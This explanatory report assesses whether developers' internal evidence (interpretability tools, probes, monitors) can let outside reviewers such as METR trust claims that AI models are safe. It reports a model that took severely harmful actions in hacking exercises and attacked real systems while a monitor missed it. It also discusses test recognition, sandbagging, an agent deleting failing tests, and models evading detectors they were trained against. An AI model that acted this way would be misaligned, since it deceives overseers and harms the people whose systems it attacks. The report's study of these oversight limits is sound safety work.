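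The UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". This applies to monitors that read text as well as those that read activations.

### The limits of case reports

Companies choose which investigations to publish, and they have less reason to publish those that found nothing. Even accurate reports can therefore mislead readers about how useful a tool is. Suppose a team uses an interpretability tool on 50 puzzling behaviours, finds a confirmed cause for five and describes only those five in its system cards. The tool's success rate is 10%, but readers see five successes and no failures. If ordinary questioning would have found four of the five causes, the tool made a difference in only one of the 50 cases.

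Missed problems are even harder to count, because a company can only report the ones it later discovers. Before the incidents became public, Anthropic judged in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model was about as well aligned as Opus 4.8. It later found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs of a simulated hacking exercise, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audit had given no warning of misalignment this serious. The mistake was discovered because the model attacked real systems, and a flaw that caused no visible incident might have gone unnoticed.

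Most cases also lack a comparison with what the same people would have concluded without the tool. A company could make this comparison by giving two teams the same transcript and the same amount of time, but giving only one team access to activations. Both teams would commit to an explanation before anyone tested it. Replays or training experiments could then show which explanation led to better predictions. Anthropic already has most of what this test requires, since it replays incidents from chosen points and can search its training data.

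Anthropic's incident reports include unfavourable results, such as the withdrawn claim about belief and the monitor that missed Mythos 5. The company also says it is setting up a regular process, with clear criteria, for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour between system card releases. If those criteria covered every investigation in which staff used an internal tool, even when it found nothing, readers could start to estimate how often such tools help.

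## Whether outside reviewers can rely on internal evidence

Outsiders mostly learn about a company's models from the company itself. A company's claim that it looked for problems and found none needs much more support than a claim that it found one.

One good example can be enough to show that a problem exists. If an agent deleted a customer's files, a reviewer can see this in the transcript and may be able to reproduce it by running the same prompt. The finding holds even if the company missed many other problems. If a finding is based on activations alone, the reviewer also needs to know how often the same tool gives the same reading on a harmless model.

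The value of finding nothing depends on the detection rate $d$, which is the chance that a method catches a flaw when applied to the right material. It also depends on coverage $c$, the chance that the flaw lies somewhere the auditors looked. If a reviewer thought beforehand that a serious flaw had probability $\pi$, then after a clean result the probability is

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{\pi(1-cd)}{1-\pi cd},$$

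ignoring false alarms. Suppose $\pi$ is 10%. With full coverage and a detection rate of 90%, a clean result lowers the probability to 1.1%. With a detection rate of 13%, roughly what a single auditing agent achieved with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on a planted flaw, it falls only to 8.8%. If the detection rate is 90% but the auditors covered only half of the places where the flaw could be, it falls to 5.8%. A reviewer who knows neither $c$ nor $d$ can't tell how reassuring a clean result is.

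Measuring $d$ requires cases where the flaw is already known, and small tests leave a lot of doubt. If a method catches all of $n$ independent cases, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate is

$$d_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is 47% after four cases and about 90% after 29. The test cases also have to resemble the flaw the reviewer is worried about.

Anthropic's search for hacking incidents shows how an internal search can miss relevant transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. Staff noticed only while gathering material for METR that they had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review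 the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Its coverage was much better, but four cases are a weak test of how well it detects incidents, especially since all four came from exercises built by the same outside partner.

### Why interpretability may not rule out deception

Some researchers have hoped that looking inside a model could let overseers trust an evaluation that finds no problems. A deceptive model can tell overseers what they want to hear, but faking the computation behind its words seems much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He argues that developers can currently find jailbreaks only by trial and error, but that looking inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically.

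Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once accepted the argument about deception but rejected it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a personal post from May 2025. He thinks its proponents recognise that outputs can mislead but wrongly assume that internal methods do not have equally serious problems.

Nanda gives several reasons to doubt that outside reviewers can rely on internal evidence. Interpretability tools make errors, partly because networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns of activity. Researchers can't easily measure those errors because there is usually no answer key for what a model is "thinking". It is also very hard to prove that a model has no deceptive mechanism, since auditors who don't find one may have overlooked it. These problems would remain even if the model didn't try to hide its thoughts.

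Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. By the formula above, showing that a single detector catches 99.9% of cases would take nearly 3,000 independent test cases without a miss, but AuditBench has only 14 planted behaviours.

In principle, auditors could avoid searching for a hidden mechanism by understanding almost all of a model and running only the part they understood. But nobody has explained a large model nearly that completely, and an explanation that looks complete may leave something out. For example, the exact strength of a sparse autoencoder feature can carry information that is missing from its label.

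A reviewer might settle for knowing whether signs of deception are becoming rarer from one model to the next. This doesn't require finding every flaw, but the interpretability tool must work equally well on both models. If a probe flags the newer model less often, that model may be more honest, or it may represent deception in a way the probe can't detect.

Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth using as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy". It could also strengthen the other layers, which might include reading a model's chain of thought, editing that reasoning so the model believes it has ruled out being tested, and asking many copies the same question to look for inconsistent answers. Each layer is imperfect, but a model would have to get past all of them.

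The argument is mainly about superintelligent systems and current lines of research. Nanda is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover, and thinks imperfect safeguards could help a great deal with less capable systems. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda described becoming "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work, but still argued for using a range of methods.

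In 2025, Nanda considered chain-of-thought monitoring easier to apply than interpretability. That advantage has shrunk because some leading models now write down less of their reasoning.

### Why evidence may need to rest on behaviour

A correct internal finding may still fail to persuade the people who have to act on it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that getting a company to withdraw a model or spend much more on safety requires evidence based at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

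In one of Redwood's examples, researchers have trained a tool to read honest predictions from a model's activations. The tool reports that an action would have very bad consequences and is unlikely to be an accident, but nobody can see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation. Redwood doubts that this would trigger a strong response, no matter how well the tool had been tested. Redwood has the same doubt about a deception probe whose scores rise when researchers give the model a fake opportunity to escape.

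This is a prediction about how people would react, and the essay does not test it. The sandbagging game offers some support, because the auditors had good probe evidence against Cedar but did not trust it enough to act. But people in experiments often accepted AI-written explanations too readily. Some decision-makers might therefore act on internal evidence that is too weak to justify it, which is another reason to ask for supporting behavioural evidence.

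Redwood makes an exception for internal readings that predict behaviour. Evidence of malign-looking reasoning could be convincing if the malign parts also predict what the model does. Suppose that a probe flags 50 of 1,000 coding runs before the agent has edited anything, and the agent later deletes a failing test in 30 of the flagged runs (60%) and 10 of the other 950 (about 1%). A reviewer can verify that the probe predicts deletions by counting them in each group, without deciding whether it detects an intention to cheat. The count is convincing only if the researchers fixed the probe and its threshold before seeing the results. Reviewers cannot do this check for misconduct that has never occurred in a test, which is where overseers would most want internal evidence.

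Internal methods have other uses even if their readings persuade few people. They could help researchers find an input that makes the model do something plainly wrong, though Redwood warns against searching too hard for one, because enough optimisation might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence can also support one interpretation of behaviour that everyone can see, as in the PyPI incident. Redwood thinks it can play a modest part in such an argument but should not be the main evidence. A company could also promise in advance to take certain steps if a detector gave a certain result, so that nobody would need persuading later.

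One reader took the essay as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their findings better. Clearer explanations might have helped with Cedar, but they would help less when the harm itself is too complicated for people to understand. Redwood accepts that in such cases a misaligned system could do harm without leaving evidence that would convince people.

Another reader questioned Redwood's suggestion that developers could use a sufficiently robust detector to compare ways of removing misalignment. Choosing whichever method lowers the detector's readings could favour models whose misalignment the detector can't see, much as training with lie detectors can produce models that evade them.

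### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 covering its models up to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. The report also acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

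In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions when Anthropic checked the review.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would probably have given the same answer for a more dangerous model, that answer is little evidence of safety. Examples that Anthropic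 withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed mainly because model capabilities were limited, a reason that did not depend on internal evidence. Anthropic often uses interpretability in its alignment assessments, but for this review METR had only a written report, so it could not recalculate any internal finding. Its agreement therefore doesn't validate Anthropic's interpretability tools. Its main reason also becomes less reassuring as models improve, and Anthropic has released more capable ones since July.

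METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It drew on the private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

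However, giving reviewers more access did not let the public check more of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them without seeing the evidence.

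### Internal evidence in audit reports

A reviewer who receives internal evidence still has to judge whether it supports an audit report's conclusions. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this with reports written by a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The model read a passage of AI policy and reported on matters such as who had to do what. Each report had to cite evidence for its findings and note any uncertainty.

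The full white-box package contained evidence about how another model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage. It included SAE features with their labels, logit-lens summaries of intermediate predictions, and measurements of how steering changed the model's output. It also included verbal descriptions of activations, though these came from the SAE labels rather than from a tool such as an NLA. Every entry came with its source and some caveats.

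Yoo tested ten versions of the evidence on each of 60 passages, producing 600 reports. In one version, the auditor received only surface evidence (ordinary notes, quoted passages and confidence ratings). A hybrid version added the white-box package to this, and a shuffled version supplied white-box evidence from a different passage without telling the auditor. Five human reviewers helped write reference answers without seeing any reports. They also helped score 240 reports from the four main versions. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is better except for misuse.

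| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| White-box | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Correctness barely changed with white-box evidence, but the reports' claims were less closely tied to the passage. The hybrid version was slightly more useful than surface evidence alone, scoring better in 17 cases and worse in three. Its packages averaged about 23 items, compared with three for surface evidence, so the gain may have come from the extra material. The misuse scores are not quite comparable because they mostly measure misuse of internal evidence, which the surface-only reports did not have.

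The clearest reason for caution comes from the reports with shuffled evidence, where the auditor was given white-box evidence from the wrong passage. It still cited an average of 9.65 items per report, compared with 10.13 when the evidence came from the right passage. Of the 60 reports with shuffled evidence, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The auditor had interpreted the policy well by reading the passage, then cited irrelevant internal evidence in support. It warned that the evidence was weak in only three of these 39 reports. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the misuse.

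The auditor preferred evidence that was easy to read. With the white-box package, it cited 93% of the available SAE entries but only 3% of the steering entries. Yoo ran a separate patching experiment to find activations that affected Gemma's answers to simple questions about the policies. Patching activations in two layers at the end of the prompt affected answers about whether a rule was binding, but the effect disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. Yoo found no effect on answers about who had authority. The reports cited far more internal evidence than these causal results could support.

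Yoo's results may not apply to an audit of a model's behavior. In the experiment, the passage already contained the answer, so Gemma's activations could add little, and the auditor was a small model. A reviewer could still use the shuffled control, which substitutes activations from an unrelated case. If the audit report reads equally well with those activations, the internal evidence is not supporting its conclusions.

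### What access a reviewer needs

Repeating an internal finding takes more than a copy of the model's outputs, and the access required depends on what the reviewer wants to check:

| Aim | Access required |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the behaviour | The same version of the model and the original prompts |
| Recalculate a reported score | Saved activations, the tool and its threshold |
| Confirm where the activations came from | The weights, or a way to have the company rerun the model |
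| See whether the finding holds elsewhere | Permission to run the tool on new inputs |
| Test whether the model uses the information | Permission to alter activations |
| Estimate how often the tool misses flaws | Models with known flaws, and harmless ones for comparison |

The reviewer also needs a record of what else the company's staff tried. If they searched many layers with several tools, one striking result may be due to chance. The company can keep its weights private, since a reviewer could choose the inputs and watch the company run the tests on its own machines.

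Reviewers have often had much less access before a model's release. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API, the interface that lets outside programs use a model. METR could see the model's reasoning and received 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. This was enough for METR's purpose, a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. But reviewers can't reproduce a probe score or an NLA explanation through an API that returns only text and reasoning. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

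In October 2026, Anthropic began to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the access is meant to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. METR will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. It also cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. How well METR can check internal findings depends largely on whether it can run Anthropic's interpretability tools on cases it chooses itself.

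Better access also doesn't guarantee independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It published serious criticism of Anthropic in its October review, but Anthropic had the right to block the review's publication.

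The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, extends outside auditing to more companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its commitments as voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for an independent board committee to meet to review compliance.

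The commitments set no date for finishing the audits, and none of the deadlines concerns what the auditors may examine. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who sees only the models' outputs and the company's own written reports.
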